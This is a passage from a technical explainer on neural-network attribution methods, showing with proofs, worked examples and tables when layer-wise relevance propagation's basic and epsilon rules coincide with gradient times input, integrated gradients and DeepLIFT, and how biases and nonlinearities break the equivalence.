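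Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether a rule derived from the theory works in practice. Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) had reported that α1β0, the alpha-beta setting equivalent to the z-plus rule, highlights the right objects when a network answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network, which reached 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 maps. Changing the question clearly changed which objects the maps highlighted, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the correct one made no visible difference. They attribute this to the network's architecture, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers, so the activations already reflect which objects matter. A map can therefore highlight the right object without showing why the network chose one answer over another.

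## When the epsilon rule equals gradient times input

Near the input (2, 1), both hidden neurons of the small network are active, and the score simplifies to $f = 3x_1 - 1$. The gradient is therefore 3 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and multiplying it by the inputs gives 6 and 0. The basic rule, applied layer by layer, gave the same two numbers. The two methods always agree on ReLU networks if a few conditions hold, and the epsilon rule with a very small $\varepsilon$ gives nearly the same result.

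### The proof

The proof goes backwards through the network and shows that every neuron's relevance is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation:

$$R_j = a_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is $f$ and whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true of all neurons $j$ in some layer. The basic rule then gives a neuron $i$ in the layer below the relevance

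$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{a_j}{z_j}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

An active ReLU neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so the denominator cancels against the activation and leaves a factor of 1, which is also the slope of the ReLU there. An inactive neuron has an activation of 0, so its factor is 0, and so is its slope. In both cases $a_j / z_j = g'(z_j)$, which turns the sum into the chain rule:

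$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, g'(z_j)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

So the statement also holds one layer further down, and repeating the step extends it to the inputs, where it becomes $R_i = x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$. A pre-activation of exactly zero needs a convention, because the ratio is then zero divided by zero and the ReLU's slope is undefined. If we set both to zero, as software usually does for the slope, the two methods still agree.

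The cancellation is easy to see along a single path. From $x_1$ through $h_1$ to the output, the basic rule multiplies the score by two shares:

$$\frac{x_1 \cdot 1}{h_1} \cdot \frac{h_1 \cdot 2}{f} \cdot f = 2x_1 = 4.$$

Only the input and the weights remain.

The same argument covers the bias if we treat it as a neuron with a constant activation of 1. Its relevance is then $b_j\, \partial f / \partial b_j$, which is −1 at $h_2$. Gradient times input leaves out this term, so it adds up to 6 when the score is 5.

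### Three versions and their assumptions

Shrikumar and colleagues published a version of this argument in 2016. They follow the relevance through two successive layers and observe that the denominator between them cancels. Their starting formula leaves the bias out of the denominator, so they assume it is included. They also let $\varepsilon$ go to zero and set the relevance of the last layer equal to its activation.

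Their argument covers only the ReLU, but they state the result for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad. For example, a ReLU capped at 1 is piecewise linear. At a pre-activation of 3, its slope is 0, but its output divided by its pre-activation is 1/3, so the basic rule passes relevance through it and gradient times input does not.

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) prove the equality by induction over the layers in an appendix to *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. They allow only ReLUs and max-pooling, treat biases as constant input neurons, and start before the softmax. They interpret such a network as equivalent, for one particular input, to a linear model whose weights are the gradient. The basic rule therefore gives a valid decomposition of what the network computed for that input.

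In Proposition 1, Ancona and colleagues prove a more general statement for arbitrary nonlinearities. The ReLU case follows as a corollary, Proposition 3(i). They too keep the bias in the denominator and neglect $\varepsilon$.

### What happens when a premise fails

Taken together, the proofs rely on six premises:

- Every nonlinearity satisfies $g(z) = z\, g'(z)$.
- The denominators include the biases.
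- $\varepsilon$ is zero, or small enough to ignore.
- Propagation starts at the logit.
- The same rule applies in every layer.
- No layer multiplies two signals together.

The next table changes one thing at a time in the small network. Each cell gives the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Change | LRP | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00, 0.00 | 6.00, 0.00 |
| Tanh in place of the ReLU | 3.71, −0.86 | 1.70, −0.82 |
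| Biases left out of the denominators | 5.50, −0.50 | 6.00, 0.00 |
| ε = 1 in both layers | 2.92, 0.42 | 6.00, 0.00 |
| Start after a sigmoid on the output | 1.19, 0.00 | 0.04, 0.00 |
| Z-plus rule in the hidden layer | 3.50, 1.50 | 6.00, 0.00 |
| Output $h_1 \cdot h_2$ | no rule yet | 8.00, −1.00 |

The only nonlinearities that satisfy the condition are straight lines through the origin, possibly with one slope for negative pre-activations and another for positive ones. These include the ReLU and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The hyperbolic tangent doesn't satisfy it because, away from zero, its slope is smaller than its output divided by its pre-activation. Gradient times input therefore passes less through each neuron than the basic rule does. Through $h_1$, $x_1$ receives 3.05 under the basic rule and 1.68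 under gradient times input, which accounts for most of the gap between 3.71 and 1.70. At $h_2$, where the pre-activation is 3, the function is almost flat and its gradient is close to zero, so $x_1$ receives 0.66 under the basic rule and 0.02 under gradient times input.

Leaving out the biases changes the denominator at $h_2$ from 3 to 4, so it no longer cancels the activation of 3. The attributions now add up to the score, but the denominator can be close to zero when the activation is not. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 1 and inputs that contribute 0.01 in total. Its activation is 1.01, and dividing by 0.01 multiplies the relevance passing through it by 101. With the bias in the denominator, this factor is at most 1 for a ReLU neuron.

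Starting after a final sigmoid only rescales the map in this network, because there is one output. The gradient is tiny because the sigmoid is nearly flat at a score of 5. With a softmax over several classes, the shape of the map can change too. If $y_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, then

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k\, \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i} \right).$$

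The gradient of a probability therefore compares class $c$ with the average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. LRP does not make this comparison if it passes $p_c$ down through the logit of class $c$. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid the problem by computing gradient times input for the linear term before the final nonlinearity.

Composites don't meet the equivalence's assumption of a single rule, and they often use a sizeable $\varepsilon$ as well. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets $\varepsilon = 1$ in the fully connected layers and uses the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, so its maps can't be interpreted as gradient times input. The equivalence can still hold for part of a composite. If the layers near the output all use the basic rule, each neuron at the bottom of that block receives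 exactly its activation times the gradient, and only the layers below depart from it.

A product of two signals has no weighted sum to divide, so the basic rule doesn't cover it. A later section describes the rules researchers added for layers that multiply signals. Gradient times input credits each factor with the whole product. With the output $h_1 \cdot h_2 = 3$, both hidden neurons get 3, for a total of 6.

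### Max-pooling

A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs. LRP usually assigns all of the unit's relevance to that input. The gradient does the same, since the output has a slope of 1 with respect to the largest input and 0 with respect to the others. The induction step therefore applies unchanged, and both Shrikumar and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues include max-pooling in their proofs.

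Bach and colleagues reach this treatment by a different route. They regard the maximum as the limit of a family of generalised means,

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_i a_i^p \right)^{1/p},$$

and share out relevance in proportion to $a_i^p$. With activations of 3 and 2, the larger gets 60% for $p = 1$ and 98% for $p = 10$, and its share approaches 100% as $p$ grows. For positive activations, these shares match gradient times input at every value of $p$, because differentiating the mean gives

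$$a_i\, \frac{\partial M_p}{\partial a_i} = \frac{a_i^p}{\sum_k a_k^p}\, M_p.$$

In the limit, the match fails when inputs tie exactly for the maximum. The shares then divide the relevance equally among the tied inputs, while common software sends the gradient to only one of them. The match also fails if a program uses one kind of pooling for the prediction and another for the explanation, for example by splitting the relevance of a max-pooling unit 60 to 40 in the case above.

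### The general statement

The induction step used the ReLU only to replace $a_j / z_j$ by the slope. Without that replacement, the proof works for any nonlinearity, and this is what Proposition 1 of Ancona and colleagues says. The basic rule equals the input times a modified gradient, meaning the result of backpropagation when another factor takes the place of the derivative of each nonlinearity. Here the factor is

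$$q(z) = \frac{g(z)}{z}.$$

Written out over all paths $P$ from input $i$ to the output, the attribution is

$$R_i = x_i \sum_{P} \; \prod_{\text{weights on } P} w \; \prod_{\text{neurons on } P} q(z).$$

Replacing $q(z)$ with $g'(z)$ gives ordinary gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues note that the formula covers fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and pooling layers, but not units that multiply signals.

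How much the two methods differ on a network depends on how far $q(z)$ is from $g'(z)$. Besides the functions already mentioned, the table below includes softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, a smooth version of the ReLU, and two nonlinearities common in transformers, GELU and SiLU. GELU multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and SiLU multiplies $z$ by the sigmoid of $z$. Each cell gives $q(z)$, with $g'(z)$ in parentheses.

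| Nonlinearity | z = −1 | z = 0.01 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Tanh | 0.76 (0.42) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.76 (0.42) | 0.33 (0.01) |
| Sigmoid | −0.27 (0.20) | 50.2 (0.25) | 0.73 (0.20) | 0.32 (0.05) |
| Softplus | −0.31 (0.27) | 69.8 (0.50) | 1.31 (0.73) | 1.02 (0.95) |
| GELU | 0.16 (−0.08) | 0.50 (0.51) | 0.84 (1.08) | 1.00 (1.01) |
| SiLU | 0.27 (0.07) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.73 (0.93) | 0.95 (1.09) |

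For tanh, GELU and SiLU, the factor lies between 0 and 1. These functions are zero at $z = 0$, so the numerator shrinks along with the denominator and the ratio approaches the slope at zero. The sigmoid and softplus are 0.5 and about 0.69 at zero, so their factors grow without bound in magnitude as $z$ approaches zero, and change sign there. A sigmoid neuron multiplies the relevance signal by about 50 at $z = 0.01$ and by about −50 at $z = -0.01$, although its output is nearly the same at both points.

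Ancona and colleagues suspect that this is why the epsilon rule gave them meaningless maps on networks with sigmoid or softplus units, with nearly all the attribution going to a few features. It also explains why Bach and colleagues were thinking of nonlinearities with $g(0) = 0$ when they called the basic rule's proportions sensible. When $g(0) = 0$, $q(z)$ is the average slope of the nonlinearity between 0 and $z$, which connects the rule to DeepLIFT and to baselines (see the next section).

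With GELU the two methods can even differ in sign. At $z = -1$ the derivative is slightly negative, so raising the pre-activation lowers the output. The output is −0.16, which has the same sign as the pre-activation, so $q(z)$ is positive. Both numbers are correct, because the derivative describes the effect of a small change and $q(z)$ describes the neuron's output relative to zero.

The softplus row is also relevant to *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023), which proves the ReLU case again using a framework that splits a network's output into the effects of single inputs and the effects of interactions between inputs. In this framework, both the epsilon rule and gradient times input keep only each input's own first-order effect. The framework needs higher derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at its kinks, so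 Deng and colleagues use softplus networks as a stand-in. However, the two methods are not equal for softplus, and they differ greatly near zero. The ReLU theorem still holds, but the interpretation in terms of interaction effects carries over only loosely.

In a ReLU network, the effects that both methods miss come from neurons switching on or off. Moving the input of the small network from (2, 1) to (0, 0) lowers the score by 5, but the gradient at (2, 1) predicts a drop of 6. The two differ because $h_2$ switches off three quarters of the way there and cannot fall any further.

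### Adding ε to the formula

A nonzero $\varepsilon$ changes only the factor. For a positive pre-activation it becomes

$$q_\varepsilon(z) = \frac{g(z)}{z + \varepsilon} = \frac{z}{z + \varepsilon} \cdot \frac{g(z)}{z},$$

which is the damping factor from the section on $\varepsilon$ times the factor of the basic rule. For a negative pre-activation, $-\varepsilon$ takes the place of $\varepsilon$. The output neuron has no nonlinearity but still contributes its own damping factor, $f/(f + \varepsilon)$. In the small network with $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives

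$$R_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{5}{6} \left( 2 \cdot \frac{1}{2} + 1 \cdot \frac{3}{4} \right) = 2.92,$$

in agreement with the step-by-step calculation.

The constant $\varepsilon$ has opposite effects on ReLU and sigmoid neurons close to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is barely positive has a factor near 0, so its contribution nearly disappears. A sigmoid neuron with the same pre-activation has a factor near $0.5/0.01 = 50$, which is larger than at any other positive pre-activation. The constant keeps this factor finite, but sigmoid neurons with pre-activations closest to zero still dominate the map.

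Ancona and colleagues implement their proposition in a few lines of code that replace the gradient of each nonlinearity with its output divided by the sum of its input and $\varepsilon$. The code adds $\varepsilon$ whatever the sign of the input, so a tanh neuron with a pre-activation of exactly $-\varepsilon$ causes a division by zero. It also changes only the nonlinearities, so it omits the damping at a linear output neuron. The small network then gets 3.5 and 0.5 instead of 2.92 and 0.42, so both values are larger by a factor of 6/5.

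### One backward pass, without division

Because of this equivalence, the basic rule can be applied to a ReLU network without special software. One ordinary backward pass gives the gradient, and multiplying it by the input gives the relevances. Arras and colleagues point out that this method has no denominator to stabilise. A program that computes the messages explicitly needs some nonzero $\varepsilon$, which can distort the result where denominators are small.

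For other nonlinearities, they describe a way to get the factor $q(z)$ out of standard software. The programmer replaces the nonlinearity by

$$\hat{a} = z \cdot \left[ \frac{g(z)}{z} \right]_{\text{constant}}$$

and tells the program not to differentiate the part in brackets. The output of the network stays the same, but the derivative of this expression is now $g(z)/z$. If $z$ is exactly zero, the programmer sets the output to a constant, and no relevance passes through. For GELU and SiLU this is harmless, because the neuron's output is zero anyway.

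Arras and colleagues timed this approach on AttnLRP, a variant of LRP for transformers, against a toolbox that computes the relevances explicitly in each layer. Over 1,000 sentences, the median speed-up was 1.83 to 1.98 times on the language model BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the graphics card. Some of this gain may come from how the two programs were written.

They also show that the same trick can reproduce the z-plus rule, by changing how the program differentiates the weighted sums. So a rule that is a modified gradient times the input can be close to the real gradient or far from it, depending on the size of the modification. For the basic rule on a ReLU network, the modification is zero.

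Shrikumar and colleagues write that gradient times input solves the problem of numerical instability altogether. It does remove the instability in the arithmetic, but the large messages that nearly cancel remain. With $x_2$ at 1.99, gradient times input sends the same 4 and −3.98 through $h_1$ as the basic rule. These values come from the weights, not from rounding error.

### What the basic rule inherits

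Because the results are the same, every weakness of gradient times input on ReLU networks is also a weakness of the basic rule. Noise is probably the most serious. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every boundary where a neuron switches on or off. The table shows what happens when $x_2$ moves across the boundary at which $h_1$ switches off:

| | $x_2 = 1.99$ | $x_2 = 2.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 5.00 | 5.02 |
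| Basic rule and gradient times input | 6.00, 0.00 | 2.00, 4.02 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 1.42, 2.73 | 1.39, 2.80 |

The score hardly changes, but most of the credit moves from one input to the other. A deep network has many such boundaries, and a small change to an image can cross several at once. This makes the maps noisy, even though each one exactly describes the linear model that applies at that point. Ancona and colleagues see this kind of noise in the maps of every gradient-based method they test on Inception V3, a deep image classifier.

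With $\varepsilon = 1$ there is no jump. The damping factor of $h_1$ falls to zero as the neuron approaches its threshold, so the neuron has already stopped passing on relevance when it switches off. This gives a more precise reason for the benefit that Bassi and colleagues found in training deep networks, and it means that a useful $\varepsilon$ must be large enough to break the equivalence. The usual alternative is to average gradients over many altered copies of the input. Arras and colleagues object that this requires extra passes through the network, as well as choices, such as the number and kind of alterations, that users can't tune when they don't know the right explanation. The epsilon rule needs only one backward pass, but users have the same problem choosing $\varepsilon$.

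Noise in the data is a separate problem. Kindermans and colleagues consider inputs that mix a signal with distracting variation. A good detector must cancel the distraction, so its weights depend on the distraction as well as the signal. In the neuron $h_1$, for example, if $x_1$ contains a signal plus interference and $x_2$ contains only the interference, then $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal. The basic rule gives $x_2$ negative relevance, although $x_2$ carries no information about the signal. This correctly describes the network's arithmetic, but it would mislead a user who wants to know where the signal is.

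Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons, and added random noise to the pixels. Without noise, the basic rule produced crisp maps, partly because black pixels have the value 0 and so always get a relevance of 0. As the noise increased, the maps deteriorated, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. So some of the crispness came from the image rather than from anything the network had learned. The test was small and they judged the maps by eye, but the role of the zeros follows directly from the formula.

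The basic rule has the same saturation problem as gradient times input. In the one-ReLU network of Sundararajan and colleagues, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, both methods assign $x$ zero relevance at $x = 2$. The ReLU is off there, so it receives no relevance, and the basic rule assigns the whole score to the output's bias of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues make this problem their main objection to gradient methods, since a ReLU that does not fire can still carry information.

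The gradient depends only on the function a network computes, so two ReLU networks with the same output for every input get the same relevances from the basic rule, except at inputs that lie exactly on a boundary. A fixed, nonzero $\varepsilon$ can destroy this advantage, which is called implementation invariance.

### Is LRP more general than the gradient?

Bach and colleagues argue that LRP is "a more general principle" than methods based on derivatives. Their formulas work for any function, even a discontinuous one, applied to a weighted sum of inputs or, more generally, to a sum of functions that each take one input.

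They demonstrate this on an older kind of image classifier, which describes an image by how closely its small regions match a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns. For each region, the classifier ranks the patterns by similarity, weights the top four by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and ignores the rest. These weights jump only when two patterns swap ranks, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere and cannot be used to explain the classifier's output. LRP, combined with a Taylor expansion for the top layer, still produced plausible maps for a classifier that separated polygons from circles. Regions near polygons received positive relevance, and regions near circles received weakly negative relevance.

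The claim of generality is correct, but the basic rule can produce very large relevances when a pre-activation is near zero. Suppose the hidden neurons of the small network output 1 when their pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. At (2, 1), the score is 3 and the gradient is zero, but the basic rule still gives 4.67 to $x_1$ and −1.33 to $x_2$. At $x_2 = 1.99$, the pre-activation of $h_1$ is only 0.01 while its relevance is still 2, so it passes 400 to $x_1$ and −398 to $x_2$. The basic rule is reliable near zero only if a neuron's output shrinks with its pre-activation, so it does place a condition on the nonlinearity.

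Another reason Bach and colleagues reject derivatives at the input point is that they want to explain the score relative to a point where it is zero. The gradient at the input has no direct relation to the size of the score and need not point towards such a point. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes part of this objection, because in a ReLU network without biases the products add up exactly to the score. But the slope at one point can still be misleading about what happens further away, and this problem affects gradient times input and therefore the basic rule equally.

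The equivalence limits LRP as a whole much less than it limits the basic rule. On a ReLU network with the basic rule in every layer, LRP is just another way to compute gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues say that the epsilon rule counts as a gradient method only for certain nonlinearities, and their proof does not cover the alpha-beta rule. Deng and colleagues find that the alpha-beta rule distributes interaction effects that the epsilon rule ignores, though it also assigns some of them to inputs that were not involved in the interaction. LRP can give a different explanation from gradient times input on a ReLU network only if at least one premise of the equivalence fails, and the explanation then depends on which premise the user chose to break.

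## When the epsilon rule equals integrated gradients

Gradient times input and integrated gradients agree if the gradient is constant along the line from a zero baseline to the input, as it is in a ReLU network without biases. The basic rule equals gradient times input on ReLU networks, so all three methods give the same attributions in this case, and the epsilon rule's attributions approach them as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.

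### Networks without biases

A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if scaling its input by any positive number $t$ scales its output by $t^k$:

$$f(tx) = t^k f(x).$$

A weighted sum without a bias has degree 1, since doubling every input doubles the sum. The ReLU also has degree 1, and so does any chain of such functions. A ReLU network of any depth therefore has degree 1 if it has no biases. Scaling the input towards zero shrinks every pre-activation in the same proportion, so none of them changes sign and no neuron switches on or off.

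Differentiating $f(tx) = t f(x)$ with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$t\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx) = t\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Dividing by $t$ shows that the gradient at $tx$ equals the gradient at $x$. The average gradient on the line from zero to $x$ is therefore the gradient at $x$, so integrated gradients reduce to gradient times input, $x_i\, \partial f/\partial x_i$.

Removing the bias from $h_2$ makes the small network homogeneous. At (2, 1) the score is then 6, and all three methods give 6 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. A sizeable $\varepsilon$ still makes the epsilon rule differ from the other two methods. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in both layers, it gives 3.09 to $x_1$ and 0.51 to $x_2$.

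Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove a more general result for homogeneous functions of any degree $k \ge 1$. The gradient at $tx$ is then $t^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$, and the average of $t^{k-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/k$, so

$$R_i = \frac{1}{k}\, x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ has degree 2. At (1, 1), gradient times input assigns 1 to each input, which adds up to twice the output, while integrated gradients assign one half to each.

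Leaky ReLUs, max-pooling, average pooling and skip connections preserve degree 1, but tanh, sigmoid and GELU units do not. Batch normalisation also fails to preserve it, because it subtracts a stored average from each signal and so acts like a bias. Deleting the parameters labelled "bias" is therefore not always enough to give a network degree 1. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, report that such implicit biases are often much larger than a network's explicit ones.

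When the three methods agree, their agreement is not independent evidence for the result, because they are the same calculation. For example, a ReLU network without biases can compute the minimum of two inputs as $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. At (1, 3), all three methods give the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. The Shapley-Shubik method, from economics, gives each input one half, because it averages each input's effect on the output over the orders in which the inputs could change from their baseline values to their actual ones. Sundararajan and colleagues think preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider it misleading to give everything to one input, since both matter for a minimum.

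Averaging along the line also does not remove the jump that occurs when $h_1$ switches off. As $x_2$ rises from 1.99 to 2.01 in the original small network, the integrated gradients change from 5.67 and −0.67 to 1.67 and 3.35. Integrated gradients smooth out only the boundaries that the line crosses, and no line from zero crosses this one, because $h_1$ has no bias and its boundary therefore passes through zero.

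### Training networks without biases

Hesse and colleagues use the equivalence to get integrated gradients by computing a single gradient. They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases, and compared gradient times input with a numerical approximation of integrated gradients. The last two columns give the mean absolute relative difference between the two maps.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference, with biases | Difference, without |
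|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The remaining differences come from the numerical approximation. Gradient times input equals the basic rule on these networks, so the figures for the ordinary versions also show that a basic-rule map cannot replace integrated gradients on a typical classifier.

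Accuracy falls slightly, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the networks learn some kind of averaging that makes up for the missing biases, but they do not test this. They advise checking the effect on each new model first, because a network without biases must output zero for a zero input, which may not suit every task.

They also blurred the pixels of each image step by step, starting with the least important, and scored each attribution method by how well the class's logit stayed high. On AlexNet without biases, gradient times input and integrated gradients both scored 7.38, although integrated gradients needed 128 gradient evaluations and gradient times input needed only one. The plain gradient scored 3.87 and random attributions 3.81. On the ordinary AlexNet, integrated gradients scored 7.57. Without a score for gradient times input on that network, we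 can't tell how much the method gains from removing the biases.

The saving matters most when attributions are part of training. In one experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained a model on medical survey data to predict whether a person would be alive ten years later, and added a penalty that favoured attributions concentrated on a few features. Expected Gradients, a competing method that averages over several baselines, needed about 32 baselines to match the single gradient and did slightly better with more. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they found that training with 32 baselines takes about 130 times as long.

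In a homogeneous network, lowering an image's contrast to $t$ times its original value multiplies every logit by $t$, which leaves their order unchanged. AlexNet without biases therefore kept the same accuracy at every contrast level, while the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet fell sharply as contrast decreased.

All of this requires training a new network. Deleting the biases from an existing network would change the predictions one wants to explain.

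### Where the bias term goes

With its bias restored, the small network has a score of 5 at (2, 1). On the line from zero, the inputs are $(2t, t)$ and the pre-activation of $h_2$ is $4t - 1$, so $h_2$ is off for the first quarter of the line. The gradient there is (2, −2), and on the remaining three quarters it is (3, 0). Integrated gradients are then

$$R_1 = 2\left(\tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac34 \cdot 3\right) = 5.5, \qquad R_2 = 1\left(\tfrac14 \cdot (-2) + \tfrac34 \cdot 0\right) = -0.5 .$$

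They add up to 5. The basic rule gives 6 and 0, which add up to 6.

Srinivas and Fleuret provide the formula that accounts for the gap. Scaling the inputs and all the biases together by $t$ scales the output of any ReLU network by $t$, so the network is homogeneous of degree 1 in inputs and biases jointly. Differentiating with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ gives

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

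The full gradient consists of the input gradients and the bias terms $b_j\, \partial f/\partial b_j$. In the small network, the equation is 5 = 6 + 0 − 1. The bias terms are the relevance that the basic rule leaves with the biases.

Integrated gradients hand this relevance on to the inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, take an active neuron with a bias $b_j \le 0$ and an outgoing weight $u_j$. On the line from zero its pre-activation is $t(z_j - b_j) + b_j$, which is positive for a fraction $z_j/(z_j - b_j)$ of the line. The neuron therefore contributes to the attribution of $x_i$ the amount

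$$x_i w_{ij} u_j\, \frac{z_j}{z_j - b_j} = x_i w_{ij} u_j + \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j - b_j}\; b_j u_j .$$

The basic rule gives the first term on the right. The second term is the input's share of the bias term $b_j u_j$, in proportion to its contribution to the neuron. At $h_2$, both inputs contribute 2, so each receives half of the −1. This changes 6 and 0 to 5.5 and −0.5. Splitting a bias evenly among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues suggest, gives the same numbers here only because the two contributions are equal.

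Positive biases can produce a larger disagreement, because a neuron may then be on at the zero baseline and off at the input. For example, in the saturated network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the epsilon rule gives $x$ a relevance of 0 and integrated gradients give it 1. The full gradient, like the basic rule, assigns the whole output to the output bias. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this attribution because the one from integrated gradients depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1, integrated gradients also give $x$ an attribution of 0, because the output is already 1 there.

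They raise a further objection to integrated gradients with a function whose gradient is (1, 3) when both inputs are at most 1 and (3, 1) when both are above 1. The inputs (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4) both lie in the region where $x_1$ has three times the effect of $x_2$. Yet integrated gradients give 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), which ranks $x_2$ higher, and 10 and 6 at (4, 4), which ranks $x_1$ higher. Their function jumps at the edges of its regions, which a ReLU network cannot do. But the network

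$$x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

has the same gradients along the line and so the same attributions, which means that the example does not depend on the jumps. The basic rule gives 4.5 and 1.5 at the nearer point and 12 and 4 at the farther one, in line with the local effects. Whether this counts against integrated gradients depends on the question. They account for the change from zero, and at (1.5, 1.5) most of that change happened where $x_2$ had the larger effect.

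Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map with one score per input can in general both account for the output and stay fixed within each linear region. A linear model has one more parameter than it has inputs, its bias, which the map cannot represent. In a convolutional network, the same bias applies at every position, so its terms form a picture that can be laid over the image. Srinivas and Fleuret add these pictures to the map of gradient times input and call the result FullGrad. On a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad rated least important changed the score less than blacking out those chosen by integrated gradients or three other methods. This suggests that the relevance left with the biases contains useful information about location. However, FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales each picture before adding them, so the final map no longer adds up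 to the score.

### DeepLIFT's rescale rule

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) makes one backward pass with a rule at each neuron, as LRP does, but explains the output's difference from its value at a baseline, as integrated gradients does. It first runs the baseline $x'$ through the network and records every neuron's reference pre-activation $z'_j$ and reference activation $g(z'_j)$. The backward pass starts with $f(x) - f(x')$ and divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to how much each input's difference from its reference changed the neuron's pre-activation.

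For nonlinearities, the simplest version of DeepLIFT uses the rescale rule, which multiplies the signal by the change in output divided by the change in pre-activation. Proposition 2 of Ancona and colleagues puts this in the same form as their result for LRP. DeepLIFT equals the input's difference from the baseline times a modified gradient, in which the factor

$$q_D(z_j) = \frac{g(z_j) - g(z'_j)}{z_j - z'_j}$$

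takes the place of each derivative. In the basic rule, this factor is $g(z_j)/z_j$.

The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ shows how a baseline changes the attributions. At $x = 10.01$, the output is 0.01. Gradient times input and the basic rule assign 10.01 to $x$ and −10 to the bias, but just below $x = 10$ they assign zero to both. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT assigns 0.01 to $x$, and this value grows continuously from zero as $x$ passes 10. DeepLIFT never assigns anything to a bias, because the bias is the same for the input and the baseline.

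Ancona and colleagues show in Proposition 3(ii) that DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule coincide, again neglecting $\varepsilon$, when the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and every nonlinearity satisfies $g(0) = 0$. All reference values are then zero, and $q_D$ becomes $g(z_j)/z_j$. Shrikumar and colleagues had already noted in 2016 that the two methods give similar results when all reference activations are zero, and they attributed LRP's weaker results in practice to nonzero biases.

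### Leaving biases out of the denominators

LRP can imitate DeepLIFT on many networks that do have biases, if its denominators omit them. A neuron then divides its relevance by the sum of its inputs' contributions, $z_j - b_j$, and the factor becomes

$$\frac{g(z_j)}{z_j - b_j}.$$

Suppose that the baseline is zero, the nonlinearity is the ReLU and no hidden bias is positive. For the zero input, each neuron in the lowest hidden layer has the pre-activation $b_j$, which is at most zero, so it outputs 0. Each higher layer therefore also receives only zeros, so every hidden neuron has $z'_j = b_j$ and $g(z'_j) = 0$. Inserting these values into $q_D$ gives the factor above. If the output bias is also zero, then $f(0) = 0$, both methods distribute the same total, and their attributions are identical.

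With a nonzero output bias $b$, LRP distributes $f(x)$ and DeepLIFT distributes $f(x) - b$, so their maps differ only by a constant factor. A positive hidden bias matters more. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$ outputs 2 at $x = 1$. LRP without the bias in the denominator assigns $x$ the full 2, while DeepLIFT assigns it only 1, the increase in output from $x = 0$.

### Why one hidden layer is a special case

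With one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepLIFT equals integrated gradients exactly. As the input moves along the straight line from the baseline, each hidden pre-activation moves at a constant rate from $z'_j$ to $z_j$. The average slope of the nonlinearity on the way is its total rise divided by the distance covered:

$$\int_0^1 g'\bigl(z'_j + t\,(z_j - z'_j)\bigr)\, dt = \frac{g(z_j) - g(z'_j)}{z_j - z'_j} = q_D(z_j).$$

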